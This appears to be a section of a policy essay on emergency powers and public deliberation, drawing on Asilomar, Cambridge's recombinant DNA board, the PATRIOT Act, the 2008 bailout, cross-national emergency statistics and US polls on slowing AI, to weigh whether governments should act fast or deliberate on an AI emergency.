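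The meeting to decide what came next opened on 24 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Berg settled the list of about 150 participants, nearly all of them molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended. On the third day the participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, arguing that biologists couldn't regulate this research wisely by themselves and that the public had to take part. The participants never formally discussed it. That evening, lawyers told them about their possible liability in court, and one suggested that even the secretary of labor might write the rules. Fredrickson thinks these warnings made the scientists more determined to agree among themselves.

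The organisers wrote a statement overnight proposing that most work resume, with stricter safeguards for experiments estimated to be more hazardous. Participants argued over it all morning, and Berg called for a show of hands as the lunch bell rang. Stanley Cohen, a pioneer of the technique, protested that he couldn't support something without seeing the wording. Only four or five people voted against the statement. The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, adopted it as interim rules.

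Some of the people involved had money at stake. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause. Cohen's collaborator Herbert Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Stanford argued that owning the patent would help it keep the technique safe. Yi finds little evidence that it did, and notes that a team in San Francisco broke the safety rules in the race to clone the insulin gene.

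Nobody knows of a disaster that the pause prevented. Within a few years most researchers had concluded that the dangers were minimal, and James Watson, who had signed the original request, called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations. Fredrickson argues that it is unfair to judge the scientists by what they learned later. That is right, but if the dangers were minimal, the case can't show how well self-regulation would work against a technology that really was dangerous. NIH substantially relaxed the rules from the end of 1978. The National Library of Medicine attributes this to reassuring experience, whereas *Scientific slop* attributes it to competitive pressure. Both probably contributed.

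Asilomar also failed to reassure the public. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that newspapers ran frightening headlines and that Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearings two months later. The meeting nevertheless became a model. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees its lasting influence in the idea that scientists should govern themselves. *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls Asilomar a poor precedent for gene editing.

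### Cambridge's lay board

In February 1976 Harvard placed a small newspaper advertisement for a meeting about a new laboratory. The advertisement didn't mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. In June a Boston weekly put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover, and Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, who had been fighting the university for years, called public hearings. On 7 July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) reported. The council later extended the halt twice.

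The council also asked for a review board. In a letter published by the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained why he chose residents, among them a nun, a structural engineer, a nurse, a former mayor and an infectious disease doctor. He had rejected a panel of advocates from both sides because they would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members, and a panel of experts because the experts were the ones disagreeing and some had an interest in doing the research. The board was not perfectly neutral, since it also included Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist whom Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, describes as aligned with Science for the People.

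The members heard about 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. Cambridge Day compares them to a jury and says none had experience of biological research. In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the work continue under the NIH guidelines with some additions. Experiments in the second most secure type of laboratory would have to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million could be expected to survive outside. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that the biologist George Wald, who opposed the research, praised the board's "sober judgement", and that Matthew Meselson, who supported it, was also impressed.

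Vellucci still wanted a complete ban. When the council voted that down in February, he joined the other eight members in passing the board's proposals, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The ordinance banned work that needed the most secure type of laboratory and set up a permanent city committee to oversee the rest. The university committees that reviewed experiments had to include laboratory technicians, and workers had to have safety training, according to the National Library of Medicine.

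A lay public had examined a technical subject, and its government had made a law, within seven months of the first halt. That halt came a month after the magazine cover and temporarily limited the risk while people deliberated. It delayed Harvard little because the new laboratory wasn't ready anyway, but MIT, which had a suitable laboratory, lost more time. The board had an easier job than a national AI panel would have, because it could start from guidelines that NIH had spent more than a year writing and had to decide only whether they were strict enough for one city.

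Science for the People complained that Harvard had arranged the list of speakers at the council's hearings, and that experiments officially rated less dangerous continued throughout the halt. The board declared the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering outside its remit. The geneticist George Church, who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, later said that the debate had been almost entirely about accidents and had ignored bioterrorism. The city's rules also applied only within its borders, and the Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, worried about delays, did some of his gene cloning at a former biological warfare laboratory in England.

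The industry ended up among the main beneficiaries of the review, which many scientists had resented. The council accidentally repealed the ordinance in 1978, and this came to light in 1980 when Biogen, a company Gilbert had helped found, wanted to open a laboratory in the city. Biogen worked with the city to restore and update the rules, because it preferred strict rules it could plan around to no rules. Another company, the Genetics Institute, eventually moved to Cambridge after giving up on neighbouring Somerville, which had no ordinance and seemed ready to ban the research. Biotechnology companies later promoted similar ordinances across Massachusetts, partly because lenders wanted to know that local protests wouldn't hold up a new building. According to Scheffler, about ninety communities in the Boston area had such ordinances by 2024.

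State and national legislatures achieved less. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015), New York's governor vetoed a restrictive bill in 1977 after scientists lobbied against it, and Kennedy's bill for a national commission died in a House committee, partly because two chairmen disliked each other. A geneticist at Stanford University School of Medicine (1977) had warned Kennedy that if every town reopened the debate, researchers would never know what the law required. The Genetics Institute's trouble in Somerville suggests the worry was reasonable, at least until a town reached a decision.

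### Two laws passed in a hurry

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act with little real deliberation, and it became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The House Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved a more restrained bill, but House leaders replaced it with a version closer to what the administration wanted, which few members had time to read before voting. The House passed the final bill by 357 to 66 on 24 October, the Senate passed it by 98 to 1 the next day, and President George W. Bush signed it on 26 October.

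The Act did have a sunset clause, under which 16 surveillance sections would expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006, after two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two, section 215, let the FBI obtain business records, and Congress kept extending it. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was using this section to collect the telephone records of millions of people who weren't suspected of anything. A federal oversight board reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The section lapsed on 1 June 2015, and the next day Congress restored it without bulk collection. It lapsed again in March 2020, when the House and Senate couldn't agree on a renewal.

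The sunset clause therefore gave Congress regular dates to reconsider the power, but for years most of its members, and nearly all of the public, didn't know how the agency was using it. Without the leak, the 2015 deadline might well have passed like the earlier ones. A sunset clause in an AI law would be more effective if officials had to publish how they had used the power before each vote.

In September 2008, days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked Congress for $700 billion to buy troubled mortgage assets. His three-page plan barred any court or agency from reviewing his decisions. Within nine days congressional leaders had added court review, an oversight panel and a special inspector general, and split the money into instalments. The House rejected this version on 29 September by 228 to 205, and the Dow Jones index fell by about 7%.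 The Senate added tax breaks and higher deposit insurance and passed the bill by 74 to 25 on 1 October. The House accepted it on 3 October by 263 to 171.

The law was signed 13 days after Paulson's request, so even a reluctant legislature can act quickly when it believes the danger is real. The extra days also kept Congress from granting the request as written, which would have given one official unreviewable control of the money. Paulson soon changed his mind about how to spend it. On 14 October he announced that the Treasury would put $250 billion into banks in return for shares, half of it into nine large ones. The panic eased, but the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer were also intervening on a huge scale, so it is hard to say how much the law contributed.

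The authority to make new commitments ended on 3 October 2010, the last date the law allowed, though people rarely mention the bank rescue as an example of emergency power that expired. The Treasury eventually got back more than it had put into the banks. The largest banks and their creditors gained the most, because they survived a crisis they had helped to cause, while help for homeowners was slow to arrive. An AI emergency law could similarly benefit the leading labs most if officials turn to them for help on the grounds that nobody else has the expertise.

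### Who panics?

Kemp (2021) argues in *The 'Stomp Reflex'* that ordinary people seldom panic in a crisis, while elites overreact and "politicians tend to reach for more power". People who want a small group to decide often assume instead that the public would panic.

Decades of disaster research support the claim about ordinary people. Sociologists who study fires, floods and earthquakes have found that most people stay fairly calm and help one another. On 11 September 2001, nearly everyone in the twin towers below the floors the planes hit got out, mostly in an orderly way.

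The evidence for the claim about elites is mainly a list of cases. Wikipedia's *Elite panic* cites the historian Philip Fradkin on the Chicago fire of 1871, the Galveston hurricane of 1900 and the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, after which the mayor announced that troops and police could kill looters. In New Orleans in 2005, after Hurricane Katrina, officials repeated false rumours of mass violence, and the mayor ordered police to leave rescue work and deal with looting. Writers chose these examples because officials had behaved badly, so they have the same bias as the famous abuses of emergency power. One study across many countries, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, suggests that governments use natural disasters as a pretext for extending their power.

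Some officials use an emergency as a pretext to gain power, while others act out of panic. Hindenburg's decree after the Reichstag fire served a government that had already wanted such powers, whereas many of the members of Congress who voted for the PATRIOT Act were probably afraid. A short delay or a quick expiry date would help against panic, because a frightened official may calm down after a week. An official who is using the crisis to gain power will still want it a week later, so the better protection in that case is to let somebody else declare the emergency.

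The recombinant DNA case partly fits Kemp's pattern. Vellucci warned of a tiny organism as destructive as "a full scale monster", while the residents on the board listened for months and then recommended modest precautions. But if the biologists of 1974 overreacted, as Watson came to think, they did so by restricting their own work, so an elite can overreact without grabbing power. Ordinary people aren't always calm, either. Some residents of Cambridge were very frightened, and in September 2008 customers withdrew more than $16 billion from the bank Washington Mutual in about ten days. Disaster research mostly covers what people do in the first hours and days, when they can see the danger, so it is a weaker guide to how they would react to months of warnings about a danger they can't see. In Cambridge, it took long hearings with both sides present to reduce the fear.

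## Cross-national statistics on states of emergency

Statistics are a better guide than famous cases to how often emergency power does harm, because they also include the many less famous emergencies. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, count at least 137 countries that declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. Most of the studies find that emergencies are associated with worse outcomes, but it is much harder to tell whether the emergencies caused them.

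### Emergencies and democratic decline

The best-known study is *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), by the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney. It looked at sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), covered the same number of countries and the same years but gave a figure of 59%. The estimate is therefore quite sensitive to how Lührmann and Rooney coded or analysed the data, although both versions found that erosion was more likely under a state of emergency.

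In Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney counted 54 cases in which a democracy declined substantially or broke down. They measured erosion with data from the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which draws on ratings by more than 3,000 country experts. They adjusted for other influences on democracy, such as economic development and inequality. When a substantial decline coincided with a state of emergency, the democracy collapsed 86% of the time. One possible weakness is that experts may lower a country's rating because its leader has declared an emergency, in which case the measures of erosion and emergency partly overlap.

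A 75% increase can also be small in absolute terms. If 4 in 100 democracies began to erode in an ordinary year, 7 in 100 would do so in a year with a state of emergency.

The main difficulty is that leaders who already want to weaken democracy may be readier to declare emergencies. Suppose a tenth of leaders are hostile to democracy. They declare an emergency in 30% of their years in office, and other leaders do so in 10%. Democracy declines in 15% of the years under hostile leaders and 2% of the years under the others, whether or not there is an emergency. Over 1,000 years of government, the figures would be:

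| | Years under an emergency | Declines in those years | Years without one | Declines in those years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile leaders | 30 | 4.5 | 70 | 10.5 |
| Other leaders | 90 | 1.8 | 810 | 16.2 |
| All leaders | 120 | 6.3 (5.3%) | 880 | 26.7 (3.0%) |

A researcher who couldn't tell the leaders apart would find that decline was 73% more likely under an emergency, even though emergencies do no harm in this example. Adjusting for income and inequality solves the problem only to the extent that these factors predict leaders' intentions, and they probably don't predict them well. In their 2019 version, Lührmann and Rooney themselves compared emergencies to a fever, since an emergency may be a symptom of a seriously ill democracy and may also speed up the democracy's decay.

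Tortolini (2026), in *State of Emergency and Democratic Backsliding*, finds that Turkey's state of emergency after the failed coup of 2016 accelerated a democratic decline that had begun in 2011. *Autocratisation and States of Emergency* compares Turkey with South Korea, India, Hungary and Venezuela, and concludes that neither emergency rule nor democratic decline necessarily leads to the other, but each can make the other worse. Democracy had declined substantially in all five countries, so the comparison can show how emergencies contribute to decline but not how often they do.

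Leaders can't arrange natural disasters, so emergencies declared after them offer one way around this problem. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz studied consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. Democracy declined after governments declared emergencies over man-made domestic events, but not after they declared them over natural disasters. If emergency powers always harmed democracy, it should have declined in both cases, so the result suggests that a leader's motives and opportunities matter more than the declaration itself. But disaster emergencies may also be shorter and narrower, which could explain the difference. Peltz also found abuse less likely in countries with an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate the government, which gives some support to Ackerman's opposition-led committees.

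### Powers on paper

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt study whether the wording of emergency law matters. They score constitutions from 0 to 1 on how easily a government can declare an emergency, based on factors such as who has to approve it and how many grounds the constitution lists. They use the same scale for the powers the government gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the press.

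Governments declare emergencies more often where it is easier to do so. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) report in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* that even governments that took power in a military coup seem to respond to constitutional limits. The result they carry forward from this work concerns how easy it is to declare an emergency, not how much power a declaration brings, though larger powers ought to tempt governments as well. They also found that countries whose constitutions don't mention emergencies are more likely to declare them, usually under ordinary statutes.

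One study of natural disasters covers up to 1,511 country-years in 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. Governments can't choose when an earthquake happens, so its timing doesn't reflect their intentions. The analysis predicts deaths from the number of people affected, the powers in the constitution, and other factors such as income, population and type of government. More people died where the constitution gave the executive more power, and the power to suspend rights accounted for most of this pattern. *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) reports the same finding. Bjørnskov and Voigt think it shows that executives use the extra powers for their own advantage and not to save lives.

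One problem with that explanation is that the link between deaths and the constitution's wording did not differ significantly according to whether the government had declared an emergency. Emergency powers can't hinder a rescue unless someone has activated them, so the wording may reflect something else about these countries, such as weak local government. Bjørnskov and Voigt checked that disaster-prone countries don't write more permissive constitutions, but even if disasters are random, a country's constitution may still be related to other things that affect how many people die. One estimate also looks too large to take literally, since it implies that where declaring an emergency is especially easy, disasters such as earthquakes and floods kill 15% of the people they affect.

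Their results on terrorism are similarly discouraging. Countries under an emergency had more subsequent attacks and much more government repression. This was true both in a sample of countries with Western-style democratic constitutions and in a mostly North African and Middle Eastern one. But a government that expects another attack has good reason to declare an emergency, so the attacks may explain the emergencies as much as the reverse.

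Governments also break their own emergency laws. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali classify 115 of 853 declarations (about 13%) as unlawful. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did, and political turmoil led to unlawful emergencies more often than natural disasters did.

*Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful states of emergency during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies, and that a stronger rule of law and more permissive emergency provisions both raised the risk. Countries with strong legal systems may have more rules for a hurried government to break, but this doesn't explain why permissive provisions also raised the risk.

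### The test of Covid-19

Nearly every government faced Covid-19 at about the same time in early 2020, which makes comparisons between them unusually informative. By 10 May, 99 governments, about half of the world's total, had declared a state of emergency over it. Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that what the governments themselves stood to gain or lose politically largely explains these decisions, as it had in earlier emergencies.

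*Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) measured how far 144 governments violated democratic standards between March and December 2020. The standards were based on an international human rights treaty, and the seven types of violation included discrimination, police brutality, press restrictions, official disinformation, limits on the legislature and emergency measures with no end date. A lockdown or a postponed election did not count as a violation by itself. Only 14 countries had no violations. Ninety placed major restrictions on the media, and 51 imposed emergency measures without a time limit.

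They then tested whether governments that violated more of these standards had fewer Covid-19 deaths, and found no relationship. The p-value was 0.524, which means that if violations and deaths were unrelated, chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about half the time. The test used quarterly deaths per million and adjusted for deaths in the previous quarter, health spending, the share of people over 65 and the level of democracy before the pandemic, among other things.

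Within this average, more violations went with more deaths in the third quarter of 2020 and with fewer in the fourth, and the two roughly cancelled out. Governments that control the press can also hide deaths, and countries with media restrictions did report fewer. Excess deaths, which compare all deaths with the average of the previous five years, avoid some of this problem. They gave the same overall result, but figures existed for only 63 of the countries, none of them in sub-Saharan Africa.

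Severe outbreaks could also have led governments to violate more standards, so Edgell and colleagues checked whether deaths in one quarter predicted violations in the next. They found that deaths did not predict most types of violation. They acknowledge that their models can't prove that violations had no effect.

The index also doesn't measure whether acting fast saved lives. A government could impose a lockdown a week earlier without violating any of the seven standards. Some studies that Edgell and colleagues review found that more democratic countries were slower to impose lockdowns and close schools, which supports step 2 of the urgency argument. Other studies they cite found no difference in death rates between democracies and autocracies. But the evidence counts against the claim that protecting people required silencing critics, sidelining the legislature or leaving emergency measures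 without an end date.

### Did governments give the powers back?

Many did, at least in part. Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021), writing for V-Dem, followed the same 144 countries until June 2021 and sorted them by the severity of their violations:

| Quarter | None | Minor | Moderate | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2020 | 17 | 31 | 59 | 37 |
| July–September 2020 | 21 | 56 | 43 | 24 |
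| October–December 2020 | 28 | 52 | 44 | 20 |
| January–March 2021 | 32 | 51 | 42 | 19 |
| April–June 2021 | 34 | 49 | 42 | 19 |

The first period includes part of March. The number of countries with moderate or major violations fell from 96 to 67 within a quarter, but only to 61 over the following nine months. Thirty-five democracies had violations this serious for at least one quarter.

Courts sometimes reduced violations. Lesotho's prime minister dissolved parliament in March 2020, the High Court ruled this illegal in April, and parliament reconvened. The country's violation score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.4 to 0.1. Court review is little use, however, against an executive who is willing to ignore the court and strong enough to replace it. In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele defied three rulings against arbitrary detention, and in May 2021 he orchestrated a purge of the judges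 who had issued them.

The pandemic's disruption of elections was mostly temporary. According to *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*, governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 and held about twice as many on schedule. Postponements were most common in the first few months, and in the first eight months of 2020 no democracy postponed an election without agreeing on a new date.

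Internet controls were more persistent. Kneuer, Schünemann and Bahms (2024), in *Internet Control and Disinformation Across Regime Types*, compared the years before 2020 with the pandemic years and with 2022–2023. Democracies kept some of their measures, and full democracies were the only group whose governments engaged in more disinformation after the pandemic. The study is descriptive, so it can't show that the pandemic caused the increase.

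*COVID-19 and democracy*, a literature review, also found mixed results. Many papers argued that the pandemic strengthened executives in countries where democracy was already declining, such as Hungary and India, while others found that existing problems did not get worse in the Czech Republic and Slovakia. One study in the review found a lower risk of democratic decline where the rule of law was stronger. This is compatible with the finding that such countries had more unlawful emergencies, because a government can break an emergency rule and lose in court without democracy declining.

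### From disasters and disease to AI companies

These studies are mostly about governments using power over whole populations. An order to stop a training run would apply to a handful of companies and wouldn't need curfews, mass arrests or censorship, so the abuses in the data seem much less likely to follow from such a narrow order. The studies are more relevant to a long emergency that brings secrecy or surveillance, as a crash programme probably would. They are less helpful on whether an emergency would benefit the leading AI companies, because they measure deaths, repression and the state of democracy, not who made money.

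AI also resembles the man-made emergencies in Peltz's study more than the natural disasters. A president would have a lot of freedom to decide when AI counts as an emergency, as with the invisible threats that worried Ackerman, so the reassuring result about natural disasters is a poor guide to AI.

Results about constitutions apply only loosely to the United States, where most of the leading AI labs are. Goitein (2025) points out in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that the president's emergency powers come mainly from Congress rather than the constitution.

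Counts of declared emergencies may also miss measures that bypass deliberation on AI, because they leave out decrees issued without a declaration, whatever effect those decrees have on democracy. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that many governments used executive decrees during the pandemic instead of declaring an emergency. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees without declaring an emergency, and India's government imposed a national lockdown by decree without involving parliament. Trump also used an executive order to act against state AI rules in December 2025.

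The statistics can't settle whether declaring an AI emergency would be worth the risk, because none of the past emergencies threatened human extinction. If 4 democracies in 100 erode in an ordinary year and the 75% increase is entirely causal, an emergency adds 3 percentage points to the yearly risk of erosion. Someone who believed that emergency powers would cut the chance of an irreversible catastrophe by 5 points could reasonably accept that increase. It is harder to judge whether the powers would work. The disaster and Covid-19 studies found no sign that governments with more power, or with less respect for democratic standards, protected people better. AI might be different, because a government can order a company to stop training a model, while it has no such control over a flood or a virus. It loses that advantage if the dangerous model belongs to a foreign company or if somebody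 has already published the model's weights.

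## Surveys and experiments: what the public accepts

Most Americans are worried about AI and want it to slow down. This doesn't show that they would approve of a small group acting alone on AI, as someone who favors that might claim, because a person can want quick action and trust scientists and still object to being left out of the decision. Pollsters have asked a lot about speed, a fair amount about trust, and very little about whether people would object to being left out.

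### Wanting AI to slow down

Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls from 2026:

| Pollster | Dates | Sample | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | AI technology in the US is developing too fast | 64% |
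| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Companies should stop (30%) or slow down (47%) developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 77% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Companies should stop (12%) or slow down (43%) AI development | 55% |
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% |

Quinnipiac and CBS polled adults about a week apart, and their results on stopping or slowing AI differed by 22 points. Quinnipiac's answer options included a reason for stopping or slowing down (to evaluate safety), and CBS's did not. The wording probably explains much of the gap, so some people who say they back a pause may mainly want the safety tests.

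Politico's September poll of more than 2,000 adults also asked about extinction, and about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). Only 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause. The share was 58% among Kamala Harris voters and 44% among Trump voters. At least 18% of respondents must therefore have seen a moderate or higher risk of extinction without backing a pause.

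Support for a pause also depends on which alternatives people are given. In June, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters, recruited from opt-in online panels, to choose between pairs of policies. One policy was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. When the same voters were asked whether companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it, which is close to what the ban would do, 82% agreed. People agree more easily with a statement when the pollster offers no alternative. The survey's most popular idea was a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, which 86% supported, but the question did not describe how the switch would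 work.

In a summer survey of 1,320 adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. This is good evidence that voters want more regulation, but it doesn't show that they want a president to halt training runs by decree, since Congress could meet their demand by passing a law.

Support for a pause also doesn't show that people have made an informed judgment. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter, found that just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. Only 24% got at least 12 of 16 questions about current AI right, and just under half correctly judged AI's ability to deceive humans. But the worry doesn't seem to come from ignorance, since 79% of high scorers thought possible extinction was a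 good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers.

Worry about extinction doesn't make AI a political priority either. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% expected extinction but didn't name AI. About 2% expected extinction and named AI, so roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely gave AI priority, hardly more than the 6% among all voters. In securitization theory's terms, much of this audience accepts that the threat is existential without treating it as an emergency.

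Surveys find less support for racing ahead on AI than for slowing down. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll of registered voters in which eight in ten favoured a careful approach to AI and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 50% would let states regulate AI until Congress passes a law, another 20% would let them regulate it indefinitely, and only 16% would bar them from regulating it.

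### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Critics say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as misinformation, biased decisions and loss of privacy. As *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument, talk of existential risk does this by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate the debate while they argue for self-regulation, turning public discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

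Swoboda and colleagues doubt that worry about AI's risks drove investment in it. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the worry followed. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. As for the claim that executives dominate the debate, many academics and politicians without the same financial interests also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

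In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract ordinary readers from the harms AI is already causing. In three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits, and then said how much various risks concerned them. Participants were already much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe, and the headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms.

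These experiments are strong evidence that learning about one danger doesn't make readers stop caring about another. They are weaker evidence about legislatures, which have limited time. A participant can call every risk very worrying, but a committee that spends a month on superintelligence can't spend the same month on biased hiring software. The experiments also don't show whether companies gain influence when the debate turns to extinction.

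Experiments show that headlines can raise fear of catastrophe. If a government or company issues frightening warnings and then cites public alarm as a reason to act alone, it may have caused some of that alarm.

### Trusting experts

Americans agree less about who should be in charge. In the Fox News poll of December 2025, 28% said the technology industry should oversee AI, 26% the states, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The industry came first only because the supporters of government split three ways, and together the public bodies had 61%. Similarly, 62% of respondents to the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred safety standards led by government, and 24% preferred standards led by companies. Asked in the Annenberg survey in the spring whether the federal government or the states should lead, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and 33% weren't sure.

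Few of the bodies that might act alone have much public trust. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 31% approved of how Trump was dealing with AI and 39% trusted neither party to handle it well. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll of 1,502 registered voters for a group founded by Alex Bores, the New York legislator. Voters in both parties agreed that the public, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide AI's future. The comparison with billionaires was likely to favor the public, and the result doesn't show how people think the public should decide. The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues.

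In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people's preferred decision-makers on advanced AI were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with AI companies fourth. People who knew least about AI put the companies first. The preference for scientific organisations doesn't show that people want scientists to decide alone. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) found that Americans would give science 57% of the focus in policy debates and the public's values 42%.

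The political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse found a similar difference long before the current debate about AI. In a 1998 national survey reported in *Stealth Democracy* (2002), 86% of Americans agreed that elected officials should "stop talking and just take action on important problems". Only 31% agreed that government would run better if decisions were left to unelected, independent experts, and 32% said the same of successful business people. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse concluded that many Americans would rather not take part in politics and would accept government by capable people with no selfish motives. Neblo and colleagues (2010) replied in *Who Wants to Deliberate—And Why?* that many people avoid politics because they dislike how it currently works. They found that people put off by ordinary party politics were often especially willing to deliberate if offered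 a real chance.

*People Haven't Had Enough of Experts* (Bertsou and Caramani, 2022) measured support for technocracy in nine European democracies as a combination of three attitudes: a high regard for expertise, a belief that a capable elite should govern, and a dislike of party politics. It found a group of citizens with this outlook who were distinct from both populists and supporters of party democracy. A poll on trust in scientists measures only the first attitude, which a committed supporter of parliament could share.

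### Agreeing to be left out

The closest evidence on consent comes from Verasight's *MPSA Omnibus* (2026), which surveyed 1,000 American adults in May. It described four situations in which the government wanted to act without the usual approval. When the aim was to prevent a terrorist attack on a major city, 71% found it at least slightly acceptable for the government to act without waiting for the courts or Congress. The figure was 52% for deploying autonomous surveillance against foreign actors who were using AI to sabotage security infrastructure, and 51% for detaining people after a surge of border crossings from a hostile country. Only 37% would let the government skip a budget review or public audit to update its tax software, though that question offered fewer favourable answer options.

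The public is therefore open to some shortcuts, but its support in the AI case was weak. Only 33% found the surveillance mostly or completely acceptable, compared with 54% for the measure to stop the terrorist attack. Among people aged 65 and over, 63% found the surveillance at least slightly acceptable, compared with 44% of those under 30. Because the questions changed both the threat and the measure, they can't show whether people feared AI sabotage less than terrorism or disliked surveillance more than the other measure. They also provide little evidence about support for halting an American company's training run, which would need no surveillance of the public.

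Verasight also asked whether "we cannot afford longer political debate and diversity of opinion" in the current situation, and 45% agreed. The statement didn't mention AI, and it combined two ideas, since a person might want a shorter debate without wanting fewer opinions. When the same people ticked statements they agreed with, only 7% chose the one saying that leaders should sometimes ignore the law to get things done, while 62% said officials should always follow court orders. Having a legislature grant authority in advance would fit these answers better than Gross's proposal that an official break the law and then ask for forgiveness.

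People become more willing to give up liberties when they feel threatened. *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan et al., 2020) surveyed more than 370,000 people in 15 countries during the Covid-19 pandemic. Many would give up some rights for better public health, and those who faced greater health risks were more willing to. New information changed people's answers, and their willingness fell as the pandemic went on before levelling off. *Pandemics Meet Democracy* (Amat et al., 2020) combined a survey experiment with repeated interviews in Spain and found that support for technocratic government rose sharply during the first wave. Polls taken before an AI disaster may therefore understate what people would accept just after one. But consent given in the first weeks may not last, which is a reason to make emergency powers expire.

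Trust in government also affects whether people will trade liberty for security. Davis and Silver (2004), in *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, surveyed Americans in the months after the attacks of September 2001. People who felt more threatened were more willing to make the trade, but those who distrusted the federal government were less willing, however threatened they felt. Few people trust either party or the AI companies, so a government that asked for emergency powers over AI might get less support than the fear of extinction suggests.

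Opinions about AI can also change without a disaster. The Annenberg survey interviewed 1,241 people in both late winter and summer. Across the full samples, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% in about four months. An official who treated a single poll as public permission to act could soon lose that permission.

Experiments suggest that a closed procedure doesn't always reduce public acceptance much. In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?*, de Fine Licht and colleagues (2014) gave participants descriptions of how representatives had made decisions in schools. Participants were more willing to accept the procedure when the representatives gave careful reasons after a closed meeting. Opening the meeting itself increased acceptance more than this only when the discussion came close to the ideal of deliberation. If this carries over to AI, an official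 who has to act within days can recover some acceptance by publishing a full explanation soon afterwards. But school decisions are much less important, and the reasons for an AI order may be secret.

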